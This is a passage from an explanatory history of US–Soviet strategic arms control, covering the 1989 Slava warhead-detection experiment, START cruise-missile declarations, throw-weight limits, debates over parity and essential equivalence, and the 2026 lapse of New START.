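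Distance was the main limitation. The team estimated that natural radioactivity, much of it in the ship's steel, accounted for about 22 of the 393 counts a second, leaving 371 from the warhead. The detector was 0.73 metres from the centre of the missile, and radiation weakens with the square of the distance. At three metres, the warhead would have contributed only about 22 counts a second (371 × (0.73/3)² ≈ 22), about the same as the background. The background roughly doubled between one part of the ship and another, so a simple rise in the count was unreliable evidence of a warhead beyond two to five metres.

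Looking for the characteristic energies was more reliable because it ruled out other radioactive objects, such as depleted-uranium ammunition. The detection range was still only about four or five metres above the warhead, and usually shorter to the side of the tube.

One Soviet group sailed past the cruiser in a landing ship with a much larger gamma-ray detector but failed to find the warhead. Another, from the Kurchatov Institute, flew a helicopter carrying neutron detectors and picked up the warhead from up to 76 metres away, where the signal was about one neutron a second.

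### What the readings could prove

OTA's analysts accepted the results but thought them predictable, since few researchers had doubted that a sensitive detector could find an unshielded warhead. The Slava was also an easy case. The launcher stood in the open, the Soviet team showed the Americans where to put their detector, and nobody had to search a ship for a hidden warhead or establish that a ship had none. The missile was an SS-N-12, an anti-ship weapon with a shorter range than those at issue in START, such as the SS-N-21, which submarines carried.

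The experiment weakened the objection that nuclear and conventional missiles look alike, since an inspector with a good detector next to the launcher could probably have told them apart. The remaining dispute was over how easily a government could deceive the inspector. Fetter and colleagues calculated that a thick layer of tungsten inside the tube would have hidden the warhead, but that inspectors could have found the tungsten by passing gamma rays through the tube. A crew could also remove a warhead and keep it in a shielded box during the visit. The team thought this was not credible for American missiles, because refitting a warhead at sea would make the missiles unreliable. OTA agreed that existing American missiles were not built for it, but pointed out that a future missile could be, with nuclear parts small enough to hide anywhere on a ship.

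Lewis, Ride and Townsend (1989) proposed a fuller system of checks in *Dispelling myths about verification of sea-launched cruise missiles*, arguing that secret production and deployment would be harder than officials assumed. Each missile would first pass through a special inspection site on land, where inspectors would scan it and give it a mark that was hard to copy. Inspectors would later look for the mark on ships. After touring American vessels, Townsend thought they could do most of this from the deck. "It's as if our ships were designed to make verification easy," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *Difficulty of Warhead Detection Is Disputed*. OTA was less confident, partly because the technology for marking and sealing missiles was still immature.

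The two sides also disagreed about whether inspections would reveal secrets. Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the warhead from their readings and found that many designs, with three to six kilograms of plutonium, fitted equally well. They concluded that inspections like theirs would not reveal sensitive details. OTA noted that the researchers had still learned something about the warhead's composition and basic design from the readings. They learned, for example, that the Soviet Union had used uranium recycled from reactors.

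OTA concluded that inspections, perhaps including visits to ships, could track the missiles the two navies normally carried. However, inspections could not find a secret stockpile, and a ship in port could load missiles from one within hours.

### The declarations of July 1991

In September 1989, two months after the experiment, American and Soviet officials agreed at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to set the issue aside and continue negotiating the rest of START. President George H. W. Bush and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev settled the outline of a compromise in June 1990. The American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister exchanged the declarations in Moscow on 31 July 1991.

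According to the official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, each government would declare once a year the largest number of long-range nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles that it planned to deploy in each of the next five years. No figure could exceed 880. Within that limit, a government could raise or lower its forecast for a given year in its next declaration.

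The ceiling applied only to missiles aboard ships and submarines, so each side could keep any number ashore. The rules also depended on a missile's range and warhead.

| Type of missile | United States | Soviet Union | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, over 600 km | Tomahawk | SS-N-21 | Yearly declaration, at most 880 deployed |
| Nuclear, 300–600 km | None | Anti-ship missiles | Confidential yearly figure, no ceiling |
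| Conventional, any range | Tomahawk and Harpoon | Anti-ship missiles | None |

American negotiators wanted the declarations to include shorter-range nuclear missiles, which could threaten targets on the American coast. The Soviets, who had many of these missiles, insisted on the 600-kilometre threshold and cited the SALT II protocol as a precedent. The two sides compromised on confidential figures. Both governments also renounced sea-launched cruise missiles with more than one nuclear warhead, which neither had, and agreed to tell each other which classes of ship could carry the nuclear missiles.

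Either government could abandon these commitments without breaking international law, although the other might respond politically. The Senate received the declarations for information and did not vote on them.

The ceiling of 880 did not require the United States to give up anything, because it exceeded the number of such missiles the country had or planned to build. OTA reported that some American analysts thought the declarations merely concealed a disagreement that would otherwise have prevented a START treaty. Others valued them for reducing the secrecy around the Soviet programme.

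The five-year forecasts in the declarations gave each side's planners information they had not had before, and a government caught far above its own figure would have been embarrassed. But the declarations gave neither side any new way to catch the other cheating. Each side could use satellites to count the ships and launchers able to fire the missiles, which at best set an upper limit on cheating. The same kind of promise was more useful for the Backfire because satellites could be used to count the bombers themselves.

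### Zero at sea

On 27 September 1991, eight weeks after the exchange in Moscow, Bush ordered all tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships and attack submarines, including the nuclear Tomahawks. Gorbachev announced a similar withdrawal about a week later. After an attempted coup in Moscow that August, American officials were worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. OTA considered this worry a likelier reason for Bush's decision than the old debate over deterrence.

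The decision seems inconsistent with the American position in START. For years Washington had refused any limit on these missiles because it could not verify one. Now it withdrew its own without waiting for a Soviet promise, and asked for no special checks on the Soviet withdrawal. Cheating was still possible but seemed to matter much less, because each side still had thousands of strategic warheads and a few dozen hidden cruise missiles would have added little.

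The annual declarations were to begin when START I entered into force, which did not happen until December 1994. By then both governments were expected to declare zero, a much stricter commitment than the limit of 880. It was also somewhat easier to check, though there were still no inspectors, because a single nuclear cruise missile found at sea would prove a violation. Proving that a navy had exceeded 880 would have required counting missiles on dozens of ships.

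OTA warned that sea-launched cruise missiles would matter more if the two countries made much deeper cuts. A force of 880 would have equalled 15 percent of START I's limit of 6,000 warheads and 25 percent of START II's limit of 3,500.

The presidents had also promised only to bring the long-range missiles ashore, not to destroy them, and the ships kept their launchers. The yearly declarations were to last only as long as START I, which expired in 2009. In 2020 the State Department's *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks, Part II* described work to reintroduce a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile. No treaty had ever limited the weapon, so the United States did not need to withdraw from one to do this.

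## Throw-weight

Critics of SALT objected to how the treaties counted missiles. A Soviet SS-18 and an American Minuteman III each counted as one launcher under the ceilings, but the SS-18 could deliver more than seven times as much weight to the other side's territory.

Throw-weight measures a missile's lifting power. It includes the warheads, the mechanism that releases them and any decoys, but not the rocket stages and their fuel, which make up nearly all of a missile's weight at launch.

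Advocates of throw-weight as a measure of the balance argued that it showed a missile's potential. The number of warheads on a missile can change within a few years as designers make warheads smaller. Throw-weight depends on the rocket's engines and fuel, so it changes little unless the owner builds a new rocket. A country with large missiles and few warheads can add warheads later, while a country with small missiles soon reaches its limit.

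### From weight to warheads

Reentry vehicles take up roughly half of a missile's throw-weight in modern designs. If each weighs 150 kilograms, a Minuteman III, with a throw-weight of 1,150 kilograms, can carry three, and an SS-18, with 8,800 kilograms, can carry 29. On these assumptions, the 308 SS-18s could have carried 8,932 warheads, almost three times the 3,080 that START I attributed to them. If each reentry vehicle weighed 300 kilograms, an SS-18 could carry only 14, so the size of the threat depended on how light Soviet engineers could make their warheads.

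The table compares the throw-weight of several missiles with the number of warheads START I attributed to them in September 1990, according to data summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (1991). Each throw-weight is the State Department's total for January 2005, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US* (2005), divided by the number of missiles. The reprint gives 986 metric tons for Russia's 110 SS-18s, but only 968 fits the column's total.

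| Missile | Owner | Throw-weight (metric tons) | Attributed warheads | Kilograms per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | Soviet Union | 8.80 | 10 | 880 |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union | 4.35 | 6 | 725 |
| SS-N-23 | Soviet Union | 2.80 | 4 | 700 |
| Peacekeeper | United States | 3.95 | 10 | 395 |
| Minuteman III | United States | 1.15 | 3 | 383 |
| Trident II | United States | 2.80 | 8 | 350 |
| Trident I | United States | 1.50 | 8 | 188 |

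The SS-N-23 and the Trident II had the same throw-weight, but the Trident II was counted as carrying twice as many warheads. Across all missiles in 1990, the Soviet Union had about 700 kilograms of throw-weight per attributed warhead and the United States about 290. Much of the Soviet throw-weight was not spare capacity. According to the Department of Defense's history, Soviet designers used heavy payloads to make up for inaccurate guidance, since a larger explosion can destroy a target from farther away.

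### Why many small warheads cover more ground

A warhead's yield is the energy it releases, usually given in megatons (millions of tons of TNT). The distance at which the blast reaches a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield. Area grows with the square of distance, so the area destroyed grows with the yield to the power 2/3. Analysts therefore converted arsenals into equivalent megatons by multiplying the number of warheads by *Y*^(2/3), where *Y* is the yield of each warhead in megatons.

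One warhead of eight megatons equals four equivalent megatons, because 8^(2/3) = 4. Eight warheads of one megaton equal eight, so they destroy twice the area with the same total yield. In practice, dividing a payload reduces the total yield, because each warhead needs its own casing and heat shield, and the missile needs a mechanism to release them. Even so, eight warheads of only 0.35 megatons each, with a combined yield of 2.8 megatons, destroy about the same area as the single eight-megaton warhead.

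Equivalent megatonnage is a fairer measure than total yield for a force with a few enormous warheads. It still overstates their effect on most cities, which are smaller than the area such a warhead can destroy, so some analysts used the square root of the yield for warheads above one megaton. It is a poor guide to attacks on silos, where accuracy matters more than yield.

### Schlesinger's case, and Nitze's

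In the autumn of 1972, before the first session of SALT II, American officials considered a limit on total throw-weight. The Department of Defense's history describes three options. A ceiling at the Soviet level would have been easy to negotiate, but Kissinger doubted its strategic value. A ceiling at the American level would have required the Soviet Union to scrap the SS-9 and the larger missile that was to replace it. An intermediate ceiling would have allowed some SS-9s and let the United States increase its throw-weight.

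James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, cared more about throw-weight than Kissinger did. He feared that the Soviet Union would combine its large missiles with MIRVs and better guidance. A couple of hundred such missiles could then destroy the Minuteman force.

At a Pentagon breakfast on 30 August 1974, Kissinger suggested offering the Soviets a lead in launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVed launchers. Schlesinger dismissed MIRVs as "a lot of crap" if the missiles carrying them lacked accuracy and throw-weight. He cited the Poseidon, whose warheads were too small and inaccurate to destroy a hardened silo, and thought the 656 American submarine missiles were nearly useless against the Soviet Union's 1,360 silos. He reasoned that an American lead in warheads did not offset the Soviet lead in throw-weight, because most American warheads could not destroy hardened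 silos.

Schlesinger told President Ford that the United States had deliberately put small warheads on the Minuteman to show that it did not intend to threaten Soviet silos. He wanted SALT II to restrict or end the production of heavy Soviet missiles. Kissinger and his staff preferred to negotiate limits on launchers, MIRVed ICBMs and warheads, partly because they thought Moscow was more likely to agree to those limits.

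Paul Nitze, who had left the American delegation, made the argument publicly in the January 1976 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he wrote that the Soviet build-up could be an attempt either to catch up with the United States and stop at parity, or to gain superiority in launchers and throw-weight and perhaps the ability to win a nuclear war. Two charts by his former assistant T. K. Jones projected an immense Soviet lead in throw-weight within a decade. Nitze worried that Soviet leaders would take more risks in a crisis if they believed they could destroy the Minuteman force and still have enough weapons to deter retaliation.

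President Carter hoped to reduce the Vladivostok ceilings. In a March 1977 letter, Nitze told him that lower ceilings would increase the danger of nuclear war unless the treaty also cut Soviet throw-weight substantially and brought the two sides' missiles closer to equality.

A cut in launchers also reduces the number of targets. If the Soviet Union kept 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each, it would have about three warheads for each of the 1,054 American silos. If the United States cut its force to 500 silos, the same SS-18s would have about six for each. Nitze's warning is sound if the Soviet Union kept its largest missiles and gave up smaller ones, which the Vladivostok ceilings allowed.

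### What the total leaves out

Jan Lodal, who had worked on SALT for Kissinger's staff, replied to Nitze in the April 1976 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He did not accept that the trend in throw-weight put American deterrence at risk. A throw-weight total omits several things that matter at least as much in a war.

Against a silo, halving a warhead's miss distance does as much as multiplying its yield by eight. Officials in Schlesinger's own department had argued in 1972 that nothing could protect the Minuteman force without limits on missile accuracy, because better guidance would remove the need for large warheads, and eventually for large missiles. If they were right, a limit on throw-weight would have delayed the threat to Minuteman but not removed it.

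Total throw-weight also doesn't measure whether the missiles would survive an attack. A ton in a silo counts the same as a ton in a submarine that the enemy cannot find. In 1972, the National Security Council staff argued that American submarines would keep the balance stable even if the Soviet Union became able to destroy every Minuteman. Schlesinger answered that submarine missiles could not hit Soviet silos, so a president who had lost the Minutemen could retaliate mainly against cities, and the Soviet Union could then destroy American cities in return. He and the staff disagreed partly about what the surviving weapons had to be able to do.

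Missile throw-weight also leaves out bombers, in which the United States was far ahead. The effect can be estimated by assuming that each bomber carries 7,500 kilograms, the load at which START I measured an aircraft's range, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*.

| September 1990 | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet total as a multiple of the American |
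|---|---|---|---|
| Missile throw-weight (metric tons) | 2,361 | 6,626 | 2.8 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 162 | |
| Bomber load at 7.5 tons each | 4,305 | 1,215 | |
| Missiles and bombers together | 6,666 | 7,841 | 1.2 |

Adding the bombers removes most of the Soviet lead. But the result depends on treating a ton on a bomber as equal to a ton on a missile, and bombers were slower and had to get past strong Soviet air defences. Someone who thinks few bombers would have reached their targets will prefer the first row.

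### Heavy missiles in SALT II

In March 1977, the Carter administration proposed cutting the Soviet Union's heavy missiles from 308 to 150 as part of a package of deeper reductions, which the Soviets rejected. SALT II let the Soviet Union keep its 308 launchers for heavy ICBMs and barred the United States, which had none, from building any. A missile counted as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the SS-19, the largest light ICBM. The treaty set no ceiling on total throw-weight.

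The limit of ten warheads on each SS-18 was a substitute for a ceiling on throw-weight. Extra throw-weight threatened American silos mainly if the Soviet Union used it to carry more warheads, so limiting warheads per missile addressed the threat directly. The warhead limit was also easier to verify, since the United States could use sensors to monitor flight tests for extra warheads.

Critics replied that the cap would expire with the treaty at the end of 1985, while the missiles would remain in service. The Soviet Union could then start testing the SS-18 with more warheads. The expiry date was a weakness, although the Soviet Union would have needed time to develop and install new warheads. The treaty would not have prevented the United States from responding with new missiles after 1985.

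Reagan, who had opposed SALT II, returned to throw-weight in the speech at Eureka College that launched START in May 1982. He proposed that both sides first cut their ballistic missile warheads to equal levels at least a third below existing ones, with no more than half of the remaining warheads on land, and then accept an equal limit on throw-weight below the American level. By Harold Brown's figures for 1980, the throw-weight limit would have required the Soviet Union to give up at least 39 percent of its missile throw-weight, and the United States only a little. The limit on land-based warheads would also have affected mainly the Soviet Union, which had three quarters of its warheads on land.

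### The ceiling of 3,600 metric tons

By the Washington summit of December 1987, Moscow had accepted that its throw-weight should fall by about half. Article II of START I gave each side seven years to reduce the throw-weight of its deployed ballistic missiles to no more than 3,600 metric tons.

The ceiling was the same for both countries, but it required the Soviet Union to cut its total of 6,626 metric tons by 46 percent, while the United States could have increased its total of 2,361 metric tons by 52 percent. The agreed number was closer to the intermediate option of 1972 than to Reagan's demand for a limit below the American level.

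Cutting the SS-18 force from 308 missiles to 154 removed 1,355 metric tons of throw-weight, or 45 percent of the required reduction. The Soviet Union promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years, according to *START I Treaty*, a summary by PNND, an international network of legislators.

START I's warhead limit would also have reduced Soviet throw-weight. Soviet missiles had 9,416 attributed warheads in 1990, and the treaty allowed 4,900. If the Soviet Union had cut all its missile types in the same proportion, its throw-weight would have fallen to about 3,450 metric tons, below the treaty's throw-weight ceiling. The ceiling therefore mattered mostly because it made it harder to keep large missiles with few attributed warheads, to which more could have been added later.

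Russia ended up well below the ceiling. In January 2005 it had 2,735 metric tons of throw-weight, compared with 1,795 for the United States. Russia's remaining 110 SS-18s accounted for 35 percent of its total.

### Measuring a missile in flight

Under START I, each missile type counted for the greatest throw-weight its owner had demonstrated in a flight test; inspectors did not weigh payloads. A rocket stage with a known thrust accelerates more slowly when it carries more weight, so engineers can estimate the payload from radar tracks and telemetry. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight*, each side relied on national technical means to check the other's figures. Before deploying a new type, a country also had to announce two of that type's flight tests in advance, which gave the other side time to position its sensors.

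For most missiles, throw-weight was the weight of everything that separated from the final rocket stage, except the fuel the stage had burned and the shroud, a cover that protects the front of the missile as it rises through the atmosphere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, the official American commentary, attributes the shroud's exclusion to Soviet insistence. The Soviets argued that the shroud had no direct military use once the missile had left the atmosphere. The Americans noted that a country could still use a heavy shroud to test whether a missile could lift more.

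To close a similar loophole, the protocol also counted objects released before the engine shut down, once the stage was within 1,000 metres per second of its final speed. Otherwise, a country could have tested a missile with extra weight and dropped it just before shutdown. It would have learned how the missile performed with a heavier load without adding to its throw-weight under the treaty, and could later have replaced the dead weight with warheads. Objects released before that point were moving too slowly to test a useful payload over a useful distance.

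On some missiles, the final stage manoeuvres to aim and release the warheads, so there is no separate post-boost vehicle. For these missiles, the protocol also counted the stage and its remaining fuel towards throw-weight. The Americans believed the negotiators had written this rule for one missile, the SS-N-23. Late in the talks, after the two sides had largely agreed on the wording, the Soviets declared that they had no missiles of this kind. Two days before the signing, the United States accepted the lower throw-weight figure for the SS-N-23 but reserved the right to challenge any new or modified missile of similar design.

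The treaty's memorandum listed throw-weight values for existing missiles, rounded to the nearest 50 kilograms. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments treated these initial values as agreed, but either side could still question most of the other data. Each side could raise the throw-weight of its existing types by up to 21 percent, but neither could change the figure for the SS-18.

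A country could understate a new missile's throw-weight by testing it with a light load. To prevent this, the protocol set a minimum throw-weight equal to the greatest weight the missile could deliver to 11,000 kilometres for an ICBM, or 9,500 for an SLBM. The country calculated this weight itself, but had to assume that the missile launched with full fuel tanks and burned almost all its fuel, and that the Earth was perfectly round and did not rotate.

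Early tests could overstate a missile's throw-weight, because the Soviets often loaded their first missiles with extra measuring equipment and flew them over shorter distances. Any of the first seven tests of a new type therefore counted only if it exceeded the heaviest later test by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less. If the heaviest later test was 1,100 kilograms, the margin was 220 kilograms, so an early test at 1,300 would not have counted, while one at 1,350 would have set the missile's throw-weight.

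If the two sides disagreed about a missile's throw-weight, the owner's figure applied until their joint commission settled the dispute. The other side could still accuse the owner of breaking the treaty, but could not use the disagreement to stop it from deploying the missile.

### When a modified missile became a new one

START I barred both countries from raising the number of warheads attributed to an existing type of missile. A new type received its own number, so a government that wanted more warheads on a missile had a reason to call a modified version new. To qualify, the missile had to differ from every earlier type in at least one of these ways:

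- a different number of stages, or a change between solid and liquid fuel in any stage
- a difference of at least 10 percent in launch-weight, in the length of the missile without its front section, or in the length of the first stage
- a difference of at least 5 percent in the diameter of the first stage
- an increase of at least 21 percent in throw-weight, together with a change of at least 5 percent in the length of the first stage

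A more powerful engine or a lighter casing might raise throw-weight by 21 percent without much other change to the missile. To count as new, a missile also needed a change to its first stage that inspectors could measure. A reduction in throw-weight, however large, did not make a missile new.

SALT II limited new types of missile, so its low threshold of 5 percent stopped governments from passing off new missiles as old ones. Under START I, a missile classed as a new type could be allowed more warheads, so the negotiators raised the threshold to stop governments from claiming that existing missiles were new.

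## Equal totals and essential equivalence

START I set the same throw-weight ceiling for both countries, although only the Soviet Union had to make cuts to meet it. Equal numbers had been an American political requirement since 1972, when Congress objected to an agreement that allowed the Soviet Union more launchers.

Parity had earlier meant something looser. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, judged the American force by assured destruction, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. This standard measures a force against its task, so the size of the other side's force matters only indirectly. The Department of Defense's official history similarly describes the parity that led Nixon into the talks as a condition in which each country could retaliate devastatingly after a first strike. In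 that sense, a country with 1,000 launchers can be at parity with one that has 2,000.

### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson attached his amendment to Congress's resolution approving the Interim Agreement. The amendment urged the president to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet limits. It cited as a model the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors per site. The Senate adopted the amendment 56 to 35 in September 1972, and Nixon signed the resolution at the end of the month.

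The amendment was a request, so a president could legally have ignored it. But SALT II would be a treaty, which 34 senators could block, and 56 had just voted for Jackson's wording. Nixon also let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, an unusual privilege for a senator, and Jackson picked Edward Rowny.

Congress did not say which "levels" had to be equal. A strict reading could have required the United States to give up its large lead in warheads, or the Soviet Union to give up its large lead in throw-weight. The word "intercontinental" settled one point in Washington's favour by excluding the American aircraft based near Soviet borders that Moscow wanted to count.

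When SALT II opened in Geneva in November 1972, the American position was equal totals of delivery vehicles with "freedom to mix", so each country could divide its total among ICBMs, SLBMs and bombers as it liked. Kissinger's interagency committee considered three levels: the American total of about 2,200, the Soviet total of about 2,500, and a total of about 1,500, which would have required deep cuts on both sides. Kissinger expected the Soviet level to be the easiest to negotiate, but he was unsure that Congress would pay to build up to it. He doubted that the Soviets would unilaterally come down to the American level.

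A rule of equal totals made some bargains harder to strike. The Interim Agreement had allowed the Soviet Union more launchers partly because the United States led in warheads and accuracy. Kissinger's idea of August 1974 was a similar trade, in which the Soviet Union would have more launchers and the United States more MIRVs. Even if Schlesinger had accepted it, the administration would have had to persuade the Senate that a smaller American launcher total did not leave the United States inferior.

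### What each side gave up at Vladivostok

Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974 and agreed to limit each country to 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which up to 1,320 could be MIRVed missiles. The total included bombers, which the 1972 agreement had left out.

The Soviet Union gave up the larger launcher allowance it had held since 1972. It also stopped insisting on compensation for American aircraft in Europe and for British and French nuclear forces, at least for this agreement. In return, the United States dropped its demand for cuts in heavy missiles or throw-weight and accepted that the Soviets could eventually have as many MIRVed missiles as the United States had. That last concession was large on paper, since the Soviet Union had only just begun to deploy MIRVs.

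The ceiling of 2,400 required the Soviet Union to remove about 100 delivery vehicles from its 1972 total and let the United States add about 200 to its own. The United States did not use that allowance, and in 1979 it still had fewer delivery vehicles than the Soviet Union. Equal ceilings gave both countries the same rights, but whether their forces became equal depended on what each chose to build.

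Jackson attacked the accord despite its equal totals. He thought them far too high, and they did not limit the size of Soviet missiles. SALT II later set the same three ceilings on MIRVed systems for both countries but allowed only the Soviet Union to have heavy ICBMs, so equal totals still did not mean equal limits. The Carter administration could answer that the American military had no plans for such a missile, but that would not satisfy a senator who took the 1972 wording literally.

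Paul Nitze, in *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, written after Nixon resigned in August 1974, had warned that Soviet negotiators liked to win agreement in principle without showing how they would carry it out. The Vladivostok accord partly fits this description, since the two governments spent the next four and a half years arguing over what it meant for the Backfire and for cruise missiles. But the vagueness also suited Washington, because it left the American cruise missile programme open.

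### Equivalent without being equal

Schlesinger wanted a standard that covered more than delivery vehicles, which he called essential equivalence. Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht summarised the idea from his press conferences and annual report in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which Senator Edmund Muskie placed in the Congressional Record in June 1974 (*Counterforce Strategy*, Muskie 1974). American and Soviet forces did not have to match feature by feature, but the differences could not all favour the Soviet Union. Schlesinger also found it unacceptable that the Soviets might threaten major parts of the American force without the United States "being able to pose a comparable threat".

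The second condition was stricter than the first. The United States could meet the first if its lead in submarine warheads made up for the Soviet Union's large land-based missiles. To meet the second, it needed weapons that could destroy Soviet silos, which the submarine missiles of the day could not do. The Pentagon's official history likewise describes essential equivalence as mainly a matter of rough equality in throw-weight. Critics and supporters of the phrase were therefore not always arguing about the same standard.

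Harold Brown kept the term under Carter and broke it into four conditions, which he set out in his annual reports:

- Soviet nuclear forces must not become usable for political pressure, coercion or military advantage.
- The balance must stay stable, especially in a crisis.
- American advantages in some characteristics must offset any Soviet advantages in others.
- The American force must neither be inferior in performance nor appear so.

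The condition about appearances predated the Carter administration. Nitze listed "both the reality and appearance of equality" as the American delegation's first aim, ahead of crisis stability and slowing the arms competition.

Offsetting was necessary because each country led on some measures. The figures for delivery vehicles, warheads and throw-weight come from the declarations of 1979 and Brown's estimates for 1980. The judgements on megatonnage (the total explosive yield of a force) and accuracy come from earlier in the 1970s.

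| Measure | Leader | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles, 1979 | Soviet Union | 2,504 to 2,283 |
| Warheads and bombs, 1980 | United States | about 9,200 to 6,000 |
| Missile throw-weight, 1980 | Soviet Union | 11.8 to 7.2 million lb |
| Total megatonnage, 1974 | Soviet Union | A clear lead, by Schlesinger's account |
| Missile accuracy, 1972 | United States | A clear lead, but Soviet guidance was improving |

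To reach a single verdict from such a table, an analyst has to decide how much of one measure makes up for a given amount of another. Suppose the analyst gives the first three measures equal weight. Dividing each Soviet figure by the American one gives 1.10, 0.65 and 1.64, which average 1.13, a Soviet lead of 13 percent. Dividing each American figure by the Soviet one gives 0.91, 1.53 and 0.61, which average 1.02, an American lead of 2 percent. An analyst on either side who used his own country's force as the baseline would therefore find the other side ahead.

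That contradiction comes from averaging ratios. The standard fix is to multiply the three ratios and take the cube root, which gives a Soviet lead of about 5 percent whichever side's figures are the denominator. The choice of weights is harder to resolve. If warheads count double, on the argument that they do the damage, the 5 percent Soviet lead becomes a 7 percent American lead. Adding megatonnage would shift the result back toward the Soviet Union, and adding accuracy would shift it toward the United States.

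The five measures are also not independent, because throw-weight limits the number and size of the warheads a missile can carry. Counting throw-weight, warheads and megatonnage separately therefore means partly counting the same capacity three times.

### How anyone could tell

McNamara's standard had a fairly clear test. Analysts could estimate how many American weapons would survive an attack and what those weapons could destroy, and although they disagreed about the inputs, they knew what result would count as failure. Essential equivalence had no comparable threshold, because its condition on offsets depended on weights that nobody had agreed on, and its condition on appearances depended on what other people believed.

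Schlesinger thought those beliefs mattered because foreign leaders acted partly on how they saw the nuclear balance. Robert Kennedy, a former arms control official, discussed this claim in the first essay of *Essays on Measures of the Strategic Balance* (Kennedy, Fair and colleagues, 1977), an Army War College collection. He agreed that there was some relationship but doubted that it was strong. Americans had come to think the balance was moving against them because of a weaker position in Asia, the oil exporters' cartel, setbacks in the Middle East, and Soviet gains in Africa. In his view, these had little to do with long-range missiles. The United States had fought in Korea and Vietnam with a large nuclear lead, and it accepted what many people called defeat without using nuclear weapons.

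Kennedy proposed a different accounting, in which the overall balance depends on the separate balances in long-range nuclear, shorter-range nuclear and conventional forces. He argued that the more destructive the weapons, the less their balance should count, because governments are less able to use them. Conventional forces would then count most. A United States Army research institute had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but not all of its authors agreed. In the last essay, Thomas Wilborn still regarded long-range nuclear forces as the critical part of the balance, though he thought they were usually overrated.

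The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which advocates of superiority usually cited, does not settle the matter either, because the United States had both far more strategic weapons and much stronger conventional forces around the island. The Soviet Union's decision to back down is therefore consistent with Schlesinger's view and with Kennedy's.

A standard that depends on appearances is also awkwardly circular, because American officials were among the main sources of foreign opinion about the balance. When a Secretary of Defense told Congress that the United States was falling behind, he was asking for money to prevent a perception of weakness, but he may also have been creating that perception. If an ally then worried about American weakness, the worry would have been evidence for his claim, even if nothing about the weapons had changed.

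### What superiority was worth

Kissinger lost patience with the discussion at a press conference in Moscow in July 1974. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked, and what could anyone do with it with arsenals that large? He meant that once each country could destroy the other after any attack, a lead in some category gave neither a usable advantage.

Nitze quoted the remark as the centre of a view he opposed. In his summary, people who found superiority meaningless would end up accepting a Soviet lead and writing it into treaties to improve relations with Moscow. He asked how much inferiority they would tolerate, and whether a deterrent like France's would be enough. He also objected to counting every weapon in the inventory, as people did when they said both sides had more than enough. Nitze thought the weapons that mattered were those on alert that worked reliably,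 would survive an attack, could get through the defences and would still receive orders. He wanted to compare them as they would stand five to fifteen years ahead, when new Soviet missiles would be in service.

The summary was unfair to Kissinger in one respect, because the accord he and Ford brought back from Vladivostok in November set equal totals and did not codify Soviet superiority. He later blamed his outburst on fatigue and exasperation. Nitze's distinction between weapons owned and weapons likely to survive is strong, but it also weakens the case for equal totals, since two countries with 2,400 delivery vehicles each could have very different numbers left after an attack.

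Some Americans wanted equality mainly because of how the public would react to inferiority. Nitze recalled disagreeing about the most important aim of the talks with Elliot Richardson, who was Secretary of Defense for a few months in 1973. Nitze favored crisis stability, while Richardson put essential equivalence first because he had been impressed by an argument of the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Huntington held that the American public would not tolerate inferiority for long, and that the danger of war would be greatest if the Soviets gained a clear lead and the United States then set out to close it.

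If Huntington was right, equal totals had value even if the missing launchers would have made no military difference, because they kept the public from demanding a sudden build-up. His argument gives weaker support for any particular measure of equality. Voters could follow a comparison of launchers much more easily than a comparison of throw-weight, so a treaty with equal launcher totals might have reassured them while the balance that worried Nitze got worse. Equal totals did not reassure enough senators to pass SALT II.

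By the end of the decade, Washington had used several names for the strategic balance it wanted with the Soviet Union. Warner Schilling, a political scientist at Columbia University, reviewed them in a 1981 article in *International Security*. Its subtitle, "The Search for Sufficiently Equivalent Countervailing Parity", combines official terms that were each meant to define how much nuclear capability was enough.

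### Parity among three

The last agreed totals lapsed with New START on 5 February 2026. Kommersant pointed out that, for the first time since the 1970s, Moscow and Washington had no treaty limits, no informal understanding and no talks on new limits. Older agreements on avoiding accidental war remain in force, but they do not limit arsenals.

Two days after New START ended, Lewis and Stein pointed out that Putin's offer to keep observing its ceilings would have preserved the numbers without the rules behind them. Without agreed definitions or inspections, each government could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon. Lewis thought the United States could probably reopen the submarine tubes it had disabled to comply with the treaty. He also complained that Putin treated Russia's new Oreshnik missile as intercontinental or intermediate-range, whichever suited him at the time.

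Washington now wants China in any new agreement. According to Outlook India (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called real arms control impossible without China "because of their vast and rapidly growing stockpile". Beijing replies that its forces are not on the same level as those of the United States and Russia. The article cites estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 620 warheads for China, 5,420 for Russia and 5,042 for the United States. The Chinese total is growing by about 100 a year.

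Rubio and Beijing rely on the same figures, but Rubio stresses how fast China's arsenal is growing and Beijing stresses its current size. China also says that the two larger powers should cut first, which would be hard to reconcile with an American demand for equal limits near present levels.

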